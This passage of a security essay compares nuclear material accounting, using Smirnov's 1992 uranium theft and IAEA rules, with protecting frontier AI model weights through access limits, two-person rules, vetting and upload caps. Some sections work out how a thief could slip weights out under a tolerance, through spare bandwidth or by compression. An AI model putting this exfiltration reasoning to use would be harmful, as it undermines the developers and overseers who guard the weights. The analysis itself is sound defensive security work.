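A series of seizures suggests they could be right. In 2011 a former policeman brought a sample of HEU to Chisinau, Moldova, in a shopping bag. The Center for Public Integrity (2015) reported that this was the third case in more than a decade in which the uranium seemed to come from the same restricted military site in Russia. According to Bunn, the sellers claimed to have access to 9 kilograms, for $31 million. If they were telling the truth, someone had removed a large amount long before, and the site's staff may never have noticed.

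### How Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms

The first of Potter and Sokova's ten cases is also the best documented. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov was an engineer at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, south of Moscow, which did research on experimental reactors. According to Hobbs and Moran (2015) in *Insider Threats*, he weighed uranium enriched to 90 percent, kept the accounts for it and gave it out to research teams.

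Prices in Russia were rising much faster than his pay. After reading a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, he decided to do the same. He hoped to make about $500, or two years' salary, and buy a refrigerator and a gas stove.

He described his method in Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview with the wrong first name in its title. He waited until he was alone, often while his colleagues were out smoking. Then he measured some uranium into a small glass sample vial, wiped the vial with a chemical solution, checked it with a Geiger counter and wrapped it in paper. He carried it out in his bag. The exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched him. At home he emptied the vial into a jar on his balcony, and the next day he took the vial back to work and threw it out with the waste.

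Sources disagree about how much he took each time:

- Smirnov said that a vial held about 60 grams and that he took one or two at a time.
- An aide to Russia's General Prosecutor, Mytsykov (1995), in *Atomic Theft and Atomic Security*, gives 50 to 70 grams.
- Hobbs and Moran estimate 25 to 30 removals, each of one or two vials holding up to 60 grams.
- Zaitseva and Steinhausler describe "almost daily gram amounts".

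Investigators measured the total at 1,538 grams. Dividing that by 25 to 30 gives 51 to 62 grams, the amount in one vial, so the estimate of 25 to 30 probably counts vials. If he sometimes took two at once, he made fewer trips than that. Over the three and a half months he remembered, he took about two vials a week. The "almost daily" version does not fit his own account, although the average was indeed about 14 grams a day. Potter and Sokova date the thefts from May to September, which is consistent with three and a half months if he began late in May or stopped early in September.

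The laboratory's books never revealed the theft. Luch allowed for about 3 percent of the uranium to be lost in spills and residues. Smirnov wasted less than that and kept about 1 percent a month for himself. Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* gives 1 percent as his share of all the facility's material, but Smirnov himself and Hobbs and Moran both describe it as a monthly figure. If he took 1 percent a month, his laboratory must have processed about 44 kilograms of uranium a month, and the allowance would have covered a loss of 1.3 kilograms a month.

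Police caught him by accident. On October 9 he was at Podolsk station, on his way to Moscow with the uranium in lead-wrapped containers, when he met some neighbors whom the police suspected of stealing batteries. The police arrested the whole group and searched their bags. A court gave Smirnov three years' probation. PBS's *Leonid Smirnov* (2003) adds that nobody at the plant had noticed anything missing before his arrest.

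### Why one safeguard is not enough against insiders

Smirnov was a trusted, long-time employee. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, found that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone took bulk material without the plant noticing, which also suggests that insiders were involved.

Guards at the gate do little against this kind of theft. Bunn (2017) found no known theft of plutonium or HEU in which a site's armed response force acted before the thief had finished. Guards can also be the thieves, and they committed 41 percent of the insider thefts in one database of crimes at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

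Bunn and Sagan also collected failures of other common safeguards. Researchers tested 120 types of seal and found a way to defeat every one without the usual inspection revealing it. They used materials from hardware stores and needed about five minutes on average. In another test, a security expert carried a radioactive sample through a portal monitor, a detector that staff walk through on their way out. It missed him three times out of five, though the manufacturer had been confident that it would catch him.

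The two-person rule can fail too. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where two managers had to open the vault together. The thieves forced both managers to cooperate by taking their families hostage. Background checks would not have helped, because neither manager had been dishonest.

Many nuclear security systems are designed on the assumption that an insider will act alone. Yet groups of insiders committed about 10 percent of the crimes in one database, and in 1998 Russian security services stopped a group of workers from stealing 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a nuclear site in the Chelyabinsk region. Bunn and Sagan recommend several layers of protection, so that a thief who defeats one still has to get past the rest.

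### How a plant controls material in process

The IAEA's guidance treats material as vulnerable during processing, because it is then neither in storage nor in items that staff can count. Operators first divide the plant into material balance areas. Staff must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves an area and determine how much is inside. The IAEA suggests making these areas smaller for security than for treaty inspections. If something goes missing from a small area, fewer people could have taken it. The IAEA also suggests applying stricter rules where the material is more attractive to a thief.

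When material moves between areas, the sending team tells the receiving team how much to expect, and the receiving team checks the amount. Nobody should work on both sides of the transfer. If the material flows through a pipe, staff can measure its volume and concentration at each end.

Inside an area, the operator treats each tank or production line as a separate unit and compares what goes in with what comes out. Some loss is normal, so the operator learns from experience how large it usually is and how much it varies. Suppose a unit takes in 50 kilograms and normally loses 1 kilogram, give or take 0.2. If it loses 1.8 kilograms one week, the excess is four times the normal variation. Someone has to investigate, and the operator may have to stop production until the cause is found. The operator should also add up small differences over time, because a thief may take too little each week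 to set off the alarm.

A cap on total losses, like Luch's, would not reveal someone stealing material that would normally be lost as waste. The IAEA therefore wants the operator to count scrap and waste as part of the output. If 3 percent of Luch's uranium had not reached the research teams and only 2 percent had turned up in the drains, filters and scrap, Luch would have had to explain the remaining 1 percent.

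Surveillance covers the time between measurements. Operators can put weight sensors under containers and radiation monitors on exits, drains, ventilation ducts and waste. They keep the alarm level secret, since an insider who knew it could repeatedly take amounts too small to trigger the alarm. No single person should be able to switch off all the surveillance.

The operator also takes a physical inventory at intervals. Teams of at least two people check every item against the records, and whoever filled a container does not check it. The gap between the records and the inventory is called material unaccounted for. The IAEA expects this gap to be more than zero at a plant that processes bulk material, even if nobody has stolen anything.

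### When the measurement error is larger than a bomb

The gap matters because a large plant processes many bombs' worth of material. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 percent, its uncertainty is 80 kilograms a year, or ten significant quantities.

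The operator can reduce the problem by checking the balance more often. In the table, the uncertainty is one standard deviation, and the alarm goes off in 5 percent of balances where nothing has been stolen. A theft has to be about 3.3 times the uncertainty to have a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm.

| Balance checked | Plutonium processed | Uncertainty | Theft the plant would very probably detect |
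|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 260 kg |
| Once a month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| Once a day | 22 kg | 0.22 kg | 0.7 kg |

Daily checks would catch a thief who took a kilogram at once. But a thief who wanted 8 kilograms in a year would need only 22 grams a day, a tenth of the daily uncertainty. If the plant adds up the daily results, random errors partly cancel out and the uncertainty for the whole year is about 4 kilograms. Even then, the plant could reliably detect only thefts of about 14 kilograms or more. If the errors are not random, for instance because a scale always reads 1 percent too high, they don't cancel out and the uncertainty is 80 kilograms. Daily checks would also produce about 18 false alarms a year, any of which might stop production.

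Real plants have had gaps of this kind. Mytsykov reported that Mayak, a large Russian plant, treated losses of 0.08 to 0.85 percent as normal, or 0.8 to 8.5 kilograms per tonne. In the United States, a 1996 government account of plutonium production listed 2.8 tonnes as unaccounted for. By 2012 the figure had fallen to 2.4 tonnes, partly because workers closing down the Rocky Flats weapons plant had found 0.3 tonnes there. A similar account for HEU had a gap of 3.2 tonnes. Bunn thinks it very likely that none of this material was stolen and that it went into waste or never existed outside the records. But the accounts were too poor for anyone to be sure.

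He is less reassuring about NUMEC, a Pennsylvania company whose records suggested in the 1960s that hundreds of kilograms of HEU were missing. He believes, on balance, that its senior managers stole the uranium for Israel. At the time, the US government had no security rules for private owners of such material. Officials assumed that companies would protect it because it was valuable, but the theft of enough for a bomb could do harm far greater than the material's price. AI companies' incentive to protect their weights is weaker for the same reason, since a theft could harm the public far more than the company.

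When the government did introduce rules, companies objected that they were expensive and unnecessary, though the industry usually came to accept them later. The record of processing plants is partly a warning, because American plants took decades to develop good controls, often only after an incident had forced the government to act.

### Laboratories that handle weapons-usable pieces

AI research varies from one experiment to the next, so a nuclear research laboratory may be a better comparison than a factory. Physicists at the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering in Obninsk, southwest of Moscow, study reactor designs at test facilities called BFS. They build mock cores from tens of thousands of small disks, many containing plutonium or enriched uranium. They take the cores apart and rearrange the disks for the next experiment, so the material cannot stay sealed in a vault.

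Potter and Sokova name this institute as the source of about 150 grams of HEU found in a bank vault in Vilnius, and Obninsk as the likely source of material seized in Landshut, Munich and Prague. They do not say which part of the institute the material came from, so their list does not show that anyone stole disks from BFS.

Staff can count disks, which avoids the problem of measuring powders. But there may be too many to check every week, so an operator can check a random sample between full inventories. If 100 of a laboratory's 10,000 disks are missing, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only ten are missing, the sample has to be about 2,600 for the same chance. If a thief can replace a real disk with a dummy, staff also need to measure some of the disks.

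The IAEA acknowledges that work at a research facility may vary too much to establish a normal loss of material, which the statistical comparison suited to a factory requires. It recommends that such facilities rely on other controls. The same difference exists inside an AI company. Machines that serve customers repeat the same few operations all day, so unusual activity is fairly easy to spot. A researcher, however, may read unusual parts of a model because the experiment is new.

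### Replacing the dangerous material

Some research reactors that once ran on HEU now run on uranium not enriched enough to be used directly in weapons. After this conversion, the operator can send the HEU away and no longer has to protect it. Bunn lists conversion as one way to keep dangerous material at fewer sites.

The usual limit is 20 percent uranium-235. A thief who stole uranium below that limit would have to enrich it further before making a bomb. An expert interviewed by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, considers this enrichment beyond the resources of all but a few states. A reactor that switches from 90 percent enriched uranium to 20 percent needs about four and a half times as much uranium to contain the same amount of uranium-235, so engineers have to fit more uranium into each fuel element.

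Smirnov said that nobody needs stolen low-enriched uranium, but some thieves try to sell it anyway. In 2001, police near Moscow arrested a gang that was offering over a kilogram of nuclear fuel as weapons-grade uranium, though it was enriched to only 2.4 percent.

An AI developer can make similar substitutions. Engineers can test new server software on a small model, and researchers can use one to find most of the errors in an experiment before they run it on the best model. The developer could also train a smaller model on the answers of a larger one and offer the smaller model to customers who need nothing better. Each substitution reduces the number of places and people that need the most valuable weights.

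A reactor converted from highly enriched uranium (HEU) still gives researchers the neutrons they need, because the features that make HEU suitable for a bomb are not the ones that make a reactor useful. The useful and dangerous features of a frontier model are harder to separate. Customers pay for its ability to understand and write complicated software, and the same ability makes it dangerous if stolen. Safety filters do not solve the problem if they leave the weights unchanged, as they reportedly do with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A laboratory that exists to study plutonium cores, or the most capable models, cannot do all its work with a substitute.

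### Custodians and registers for weights

Several plant rules need little change to work for model weights. A developer could treat each cluster of machines as a balance area, with a custodian responsible for every copy of the weights there and for no other cluster. An engineer who can copy weights should not be able to alter the record of copies. If Luch had followed that rule, Smirnov could not have kept the accounts for the uranium he handled. The NUMEC case is a reason to apply such rules to senior managers too, for example when an executive asks for a copy to leave the building.

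Europe has already adopted one of these ideas. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, calls for a secure internal register of all devices and locations where a developer stores its unreleased weights. The requirement binds only companies that sign the Code. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act.

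| Control at a nuclear plant | Nearest measure in the Code |
|---|---|
| Accounts for every balance area | A register of devices and locations that store the weights |
| A list of approved staff | Only authorized people and software may use the weights, with checks at least every six months |
| Monitors at the exits | An alert when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device; limits on output |
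| Vetting of staff | Background checks on people who may get access to the weights; periodic integrity tests |
| Two-person rule | None listed |
| Separate people for handling and records | None listed |

The security commitment lasts until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them, so it should apply to a model that customers can use only through an interface. But the register covers "stored" weights, and the Code deals with decrypted copies in temporary memory under a separate heading. A company could read this as permission to leave running copies out of the register, even though a thief could use those copies without a key.

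A useful register would include them. Software would have to update it, as ByteDance's transfer system already updates its own list, because a register kept by hand would be out of date almost immediately.

The Code also has a threshold similar to the enrichment limit. According to the European Commission, a model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. As with uranium below the enrichment limit, a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. Unlike the fixed 20 percent limit for uranium, this threshold rises whenever a developer releases a better model for download, so weights that need strict protection today may need none in a year or two.

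### Why an inventory cannot reveal stolen weights

Smirnov stole a kilogram and a half of uranium from Luch, and better measurements could have revealed the shortage at any time afterwards. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so there is no shortage to find.

An inventory of weights is still worth taking because it can reveal a forgotten checkpoint, an unapproved copy on a researcher's machine or an encrypted disk missing from a cupboard. Finding these problems may prevent a later theft, but it does not show whether one has already happened.

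Two data thefts in Bunn's study of Japan, which left the companies with all their data, are therefore closer to the theft of a model than anything at Luch. In South Korea, an employee of the Korea Credit Bureau copied personal data on 20 million people onto USB drives over more than a year. In Japan, prosecutors accused an employee of the Dai Nippon Printing Company of leaking data on 8.6 million consumers, which he had smuggled out on an optical disk.

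A developer has to catch the copying as it happens, or soon enough afterwards to respond. This is easier than at a plant in one respect, because computers can count every byte that leaves a cluster, while some of a plant's material gets stuck in the pipes. If the developer also knows how many bytes of answers it has sent to customers, it can compare the two figures exactly. But it would lose this advantage if it ignored small differences. If a service sends out a terabyte of answers a day and its operators ignore differences of 1 percent, a thief could take 10 gigabytes a day and have a one-terabyte model in 100 days, much as Smirnov kept his thefts within the 3 percent allowance.

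Even exact totals would not reveal weights hidden inside answers that look ordinary. An attacker who controls the machine that counts the bytes can also falsify the count, so the counting should be done on separate hardware that the cluster's engineers cannot change. The IAEA similarly warns nuclear operators that an insider may tamper with a scale to hide a theft.

Plants also have more time to react. If the figures don't match, an operator can keep everyone in the building until somebody finds the missing material. A thief can copy a terabyte of weights over a connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes, perhaps before anyone has read the alarm. If hardware limits the connection to one megabyte per second, the same theft takes more than 11 days, and the staff have time to disconnect the machine before the thief has copied most of the model.

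## How many people need direct access to the weights

A cap on outgoing data gives staff time to stop a thief who has to use the network. It does less against an employee whose job includes copying the weights to a new data center, because that person already has permission to bypass the cap. Supporters of isolation and of sealed computers assume that few people need such permission, but those who think the weights are used too constantly to be kept in a vault doubt this.

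### The dispute among RAND's experts

Some experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 study insisted that nobody can secure the weights unless the number of people with authorized access falls sharply, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, one of the study's authors, said that hundreds of people had access at the time, well above the low tens, even at the laboratories that took security most seriously. He thought this was far too many, but conceded that, as the companies then worked, their model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers did in some sense need it.

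Nevo doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees whom they trust with at least 98 percent confidence not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, the chance that none of them would steal is 0.98 to the 50th power, or a little over a third, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. He calls the estimate simplistic. At the same level of trust, 20 people would still leave a one-in-three chance, so on his assumption the low tens would not be safe either. His figures support limiting what each person can do with the weights at least as much as they support cutting the number of people.

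RAND's benchmarks do both. At SL2, the whole relevant development team may have access. SL3 sets a separate ceiling for each kind of access:

- 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data comes out.
- 50 people may work freely with the weights on an isolated network.
- 20 people may make copies.

The count should also include anyone who can edit the code that handles the weights, because they could add a way to copy the weights. RAND therefore treats such edits as sensitive, just as it does reading the weights.

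### What headcount does to the risk

Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance per year of turning, meaning deciding to steal the weights or help someone else steal them, and that these decisions are independent. The earlier formula for vault openings then gives the chance that at least one person turns, if we replace the number of openings with the number of people.

A two-person rule stops anyone who acts alone, so defeating it takes at least two people working together. If *m* people have access and each independently has a chance *q* of turning malicious, the chance that at least two do is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*m*</sup> − *mq*(1 − *q*)<sup>*m*−1</sup>. The 0.1 percent figure is only an illustration.

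| People with access | At least one turns in a year | At least two turn in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 5% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 10% | 0.46% |
| 300 | 26% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 20 makes a single insider about 30 times less likely and a pair of insiders about 1,400 times less likely. When the numbers are small, doubling the headcount roughly quadruples the chance of a pair. A two-person rule therefore works much better in a small group.

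The last column is an upper bound on collusion, because two people who have turned must also find each other and have permission to approve the same action. Each risks exposure by sounding out a colleague. A company can make collusion harder by having software choose the second approver at random, since that person has only a 0.1 percent chance of having turned. If everyone who has turned tries once, and a refusal leads to discovery, the yearly chance of a theft is about 0.1 percent among 1,000 people and 0.002 percent among 20. The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues base their SL5 draft on similarly advises organizations to consider rotating approval duties.

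The draft also requires at least one of the two approvers to be a weight custodian. If 20 of the 1,000 people are custodians, the chance that at least two people turn, including at least one custodian, is about 1.2 percent, compared with 26 percent without this requirement. So a company can get much of the benefit of a small group while many other people keep some access.

These results assume independence between employees, which a capable attacker can break. An intelligence agency that has recruited two employees can direct both, so they never have to find each other. RAND points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for and adapt their story to the employee's beliefs. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help people who claim to want to slow it down, and the same story could work on colleagues who share that view. An attacker can also coerce employees who have not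 turned, as the hostage-taking behind the Northern Bank robbery showed.

Stolen credentials are a further problem. An attacker who controls two employees' computers can make a request from one and approve it from the other while both employees are asleep. RAND's 24-hour wait for changes to sensitive code is partly meant to stop this by giving other people time to notice and block the change.

If an attacker has a 1 percent chance each year of finding a flaw that exposes every employee's account, the yearly chance of defeating the two-person rule is at least 1 percent, whether 20 people have access or 1,000. That is about fifty times the table's figure for the group of 20. Once the group is small, a company gains more from delays and separate hardware keys than from removing another five people.

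The chance that any one person becomes a malicious insider may also rise as the group shrinks, because attackers know whom to approach. If it rose to 1 percent for each of 20 people, the chance of at least one malicious insider would be 18 percent. However, a company can do more to protect each of 20 people than each of 1,000. At SL5, RAND calls for personal protection for staff who handle sensitive material. RAND also cites a US Department of Defense finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest.

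### Which jobs an interface could cover

The computer systems that Thiergart and colleagues place in Weight Enclaves need direct access to the weights, but the people directing them may not need to read the weights.

During training, software changes the weights and nobody has to look at them. Engineers start the job, watch measurements such as the prediction error, and restart the job when hardware fails. Most of these engineers should need only an interface that runs approved jobs and returns a few measurements. The team that maintains the programs for saving and transferring weights is an exception. Those programs have to read every weight, so anyone who can change them without review can steal the model.

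Inference engineers adapt a model to each kind of chip and make it run faster. Speed depends mainly on the number of weights and how the software arranges them, and much less on their values. The engineers can therefore do much of their testing with made-up values, as ByteDance did with its trillion-weight dummy model. Before release, someone must check that the adapted model still gives good answers, but an interface can run that test and return only a score. A few people still have to authorize copies for each site, and RAND would limit that permission to 20 people.

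The case for an interface is clearest for fine-tuning, because some services already let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Employees could work in a similar way. Those who invent new training methods will sometimes need an operation the interface does not offer, and the security team will have to examine each addition. Nevo suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that a company might want 50 such interfaces for its staff.

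Whether interpretability research needs direct access is more contested. Nevo reported that some people think certain studies require reading large parts of the weights freely, and he would send those researchers to an isolated room like the one in RAND's study. For other research, he suggested capping a secure server's output at 100 bits per second, which he considers the most a person can take in.

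At that rate, one researcher would need about 2,500 years to remove a terabyte, and 50 researchers working together would need 50 years. If a compressed or partial copy a tenth of that size were good enough, the 50 would need five years. The limit would be about 30 times stricter than the monthly gigabyte per researcher in RAND's example. A chart sent as an image would use up too much of the allowance, so someone would have to build software that sends the numbers behind the chart from the server and draws it on the researcher's own computer.

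Repair is the hardest job to do through an interface. When a service fails, engineers want to look inside the machine immediately. If dozens of copies are running, they can often erase the faulty machine and load a fresh copy of the weights without examining it first. In this respect, constant use makes strict access rules easier to follow. A fault that affects every copy still needs a person to investigate.

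Anthropic has described a way to allow this without giving anyone permanent access. An engineer asks a coworker for access to a critical system, gives a reason and receives it for a limited time. This might take minutes if a coworker is available. RAND's SL3 also requires security staff to review sensitive actions before anyone carries them out, which RAND acknowledges may cause a significant delay. A company would have to decide before an outage which of these rules applies.

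Across these jobs, it looks feasible to limit the number of people who can copy or freely read the weights to the low tens, but hundreds of their colleagues would need interfaces good enough to replace their current tools. Google DeepMind explains that many people can reach the weights because training takes many teams. This describes how companies work today, but it doesn't show that everyone on those teams needs to be able to read the weights.

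Automation could further reduce the number of people who need direct access. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that current models are increasingly trusted to write high-stakes code, and that it is plausible that AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. But two copies of the same model cannot fill both roles in a two-person rule, because whatever leads one copy to approve a theft would probably lead the other to approve it too.

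### What the laboratories have promised

Anthropic has published unusually detailed commitments and changed them several times. The public page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which links the company's safeguards to what its models can do, includes non-binding security plans from October 2024. The company planned to replace permanent high-level access to the weights with temporary access that carried the fewest permissions possible. An employee would have to give a reason, use a hardware security key and get a colleague's approval. Researchers would get tools that worked without direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to use fake weights as a trap for intruders.

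In May 2025 Anthropic put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections into effect. It listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls. The accompanying report also describes limits on outgoing data and presents the measures as protection against non-state attackers.

A May 14 revision of the policy that year, which Anthropic called minor, had narrowed the group of employees whom the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Anthropic included "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, but a footnote limited this to employees without access to systems that process the weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request temporary access, counted as a "sophisticated" insider and fell outside the standard. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

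The standard therefore covered employees who would first have to get around the company's access controls. It excluded the people with access, who are the subject of the earlier calculation. The footnote does not define "systems that process model weights" or give the number of people who could request access to them. If most engineers could ask for temporary access, the exclusion might cover hundreds of people. It is also unclear how the standard treated engineers at a cloud supplier, who are not Anthropic's employees but may maintain the machines.

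The weights still had some protection against the excluded insiders. Two-party authorization applies to the people who can get access, and Anthropic promised in the footnote to make further improvements in preparation for higher security levels. But Anthropic could meet the standard without showing that its controls would stop these insiders.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.3, dates from May. In its roadmap, updated in October 2026, the company says its protections will be at least as rigorous as the existing ASL-3 measures. It also aims, by January 1, 2027, to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behavior by insiders, both human and AI. This could help catch an insider with legitimate access, but it would not reduce the number of people with access.

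Two ideas from February 2026 would have dealt with access more directly. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists them among the candidates for ambitious security projects:

- a trial in which all work with the models, including research and training, would go through interfaces instead of the raw weights;
- a trial of continuous vetting for people in high-risk jobs.

In April the company chose two other ideas: a prototype of a highly secure research environment and a way to check that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic may still be pursuing the rejected ideas elsewhere.

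By October, staff working on the first project had built test environments to measure how much such security would reduce productivity. The update includes no figure. A published result would be better evidence on whether strict access is feasible than the opinions RAND collected in 2024.

Help Net Security reported that OpenAI cut back permanent access rights in 2026, and the company had reportedly begun to vet staff more thoroughly the year before. Neither step is a promise about how many people may access the weights or who must approve a copy. Google DeepMind's account of its many training teams is not a commitment either. Developers that sign the European Code also accept its access checks every six months.

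### Five tiers of staff and the limits of private vetting

The SL5 draft assigns every job at a company to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the job brings someone to the most valuable models and the systems that protect them. Thiergart and colleagues want everyone to fill in a background form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The requirements increase with each level.

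| Tier | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts; restrictions on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references; notice of travel; an escort in rooms with access to protected information |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | Intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems; restrictions that continue after the job ends |

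The company would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. Even at SL3, which is meant to defend against weaker attackers, RAND asks for extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. The draft partly makes up for the longer intervals with continuous monitoring, which can trigger a new screening or suspend someone's access at any time.

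Thiergart and colleagues consider these tiers the strongest version of government clearance that a private company can feasibly run. They still doubt that the tiers are enough against the most capable states, and list the problem among the draft's main open questions. A company can use only sources it can lawfully access, which presumably rules out an intelligence agency's files on a candidate's contacts. RAND warns that the most capable states may train agents before they apply for a job, and a well-prepared agent could have a clean record. The draft suggests that companies may need classified government contracts, agreements to share information or new laws.

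Government vetting also fails sometimes. RAND gives the example of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. Better vetting lowers the chance that any one person will betray the company, but the company would still need the two-person rule for those whom vetting misses.

The number of custodians depends on the buildings as well as the research. The draft calls for two authorized people in every Red Zone at all times, and everyone except custodians needs an escort there. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If custodians filled both posts at five sites, the company would need at least 42 of them, before allowing for holidays or time spent escorting repair technicians.

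Not all of those custodians would need permission to read the weights, but they could reach the machines that hold them. The low tens of people might therefore be enough for one or two guarded sites, but probably not for a model that runs in several suppliers' data centers. Closing a site reduces the number of places a thief can attack and the number of people the company has to trust.

A company that also wants to protect its training methods must vet more people than the custodians, because researchers may know those methods without ever reading the weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) expect that protecting such methods against highly capable states could require intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work. Some of these measures might need government support and years of preparation. A company that reduces direct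 access to 20 people could still have hundreds to vet.

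## Whether a sealed system can hold while serving the public

Even if only 20 people could read a company's weights, its public service would still send answers out of the building every second. An intruder who took over the machines that produce those answers would not need an employee's help to steal the weights. Supporters of sealed computers offer two main defenses. An outbound limit caps how much data can leave per second, and confidential computing stops everything outside a verified part of the chip from reading the weights.

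### What an outbound limit guarantees

A hardware limit on uploads can hold even after an intruder has taken over all the software in a building. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt argues that this defense suits weights especially well because they are far larger than the emails or source code that companies usually protect. He thinks a company might be able to set the limit low enough to prevent the theft of a model and still run a normal service. Grunewald and Brass-Gershovich make a similar argument in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, calling weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize a terabyte or pass it on in conversation.

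The guarantee depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues acknowledges that its outbound limit assumes this. If the weights aren't that much larger, a company needs other controls. The draft gives no figure for the limit, so each company would have to calculate one from the size of its model and how long it wants to delay a thief.

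The assumption is fairly safe for the network in the draft, which has no public users. It is less safe for a company like Anthropic, which has put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" (limits on outbound data) around its weights. Those controls show that a large public service can operate under a limit, but they don't show that the limit is low enough to prevent theft.

### How heavy use weakens the limit

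Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and each user receives 50 tokens a second, at four bytes a token, or 200 bytes a second. The limit on outgoing data has to be at least as high as the total for all users at the busiest moment, or some of them will have to wait.

| Simultaneous users | Outgoing text per second | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time to send 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6 kilobytes | 20 years | 2 years |
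| 100 | 20 kilobytes | 19 months | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 2 megabytes | 5.8 days | 14 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 200 megabytes | 83 minutes | 8 minutes |

The first row is RAND's SL4 example, a yearly limit of 5 percent of the weights' size. The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that a useful stolen copy could be a tenth the size of the original. That margin may be too small. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a thief could shrink a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, although it mostly tested models far smaller than frontier ones.

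Only a small part of a service's customers use it at the same time. If each customer receives text for ten minutes a day and use is spread evenly over the day, 10,000 simultaneous users correspond to 1.4 million customers, and a million correspond to 144 million. Text is also the easiest case for the defender. A one-megabyte picture has as many bytes as 83 minutes of text at this speed, so a service that sends pictures from the same machines needs a much higher limit.

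The times in the table assume that the thief takes all the outgoing capacity. Customers would then get no answers, and the company would notice at once. A more careful thief would use only the spare capacity, which grows when demand falls. On average, DeepSeek's service used 82 percent as many machines as it did at its peak. If outgoing traffic varied in the same proportion, a limit set at the peak would leave 18 percent of the capacity free on average. A thief using that spare capacity could take a terabyte in about a month from the service with 10,000 users, and in seven and a half hours from the service with a million.

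A company could give each machine its own limit. At the speed LMSYS measured, one machine can serve about 450 people, who together draw 90 kilobytes a second. A thief who controlled only that machine would need more than four months to send out a terabyte. But a service for a million people would have about 2,200 machines running the same software, so a flaw in one would probably be in all of them. A thief who controlled them all could take the model in 83 minutes.

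This arithmetic helps explain why the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed so sharply about outbound limits. Some found the limits useful and nearly painless, while others found them ineffective and harmful, and both groups could be right about different services. A limit that delays the theft of a full copy of the weights by more than a year and a half allows enough outbound data for a hundred people who exchange only text with a model, but not for a popular chatbot.

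RAND adds that the approach may stop working altogether if much smaller models become dangerous enough to protect. A 100-gigabyte model with a million users could be exfiltrated in eight minutes without compression.

### Sending fewer bytes for the same answer

Smaller answers would allow a lower limit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to shrink them. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. Each method relies on a small language model, with one copy behind the limit alongside the large model and another outside it.

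In the simplest method, which preserves every word, the small model predicts the next token and the sender transmits only the information needed to correct the prediction. Better predictions leave less to send. With small models adapted to the topic of each conversation, the compressed text was about a tenth the size of the bare token numbers, or less than two bits per token. The illustration above allows 32 bits per token, so compression would cut the traffic of a million users from 200 megabytes a second to about 10. At that rate, a terabyte would take 28 hours to leave instead of 83 minutes.

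However, a thief can compress the weights too. If the stolen copy shrinks twentyfold along with the answers, the defender gains nothing. Compression also requires both copies of the small model to make exactly the same predictions. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and even a small mismatch can make the rest of a message unreadable.

Asking the large model for a shorter answer before compressing it roughly halved the size again. In the most extreme method, the small model drafts an answer and asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model answers each with one bit, and the small model revises its draft. If a normal reply has 500 tokens, or 16,000 bits, this method replaces it with ten bits.

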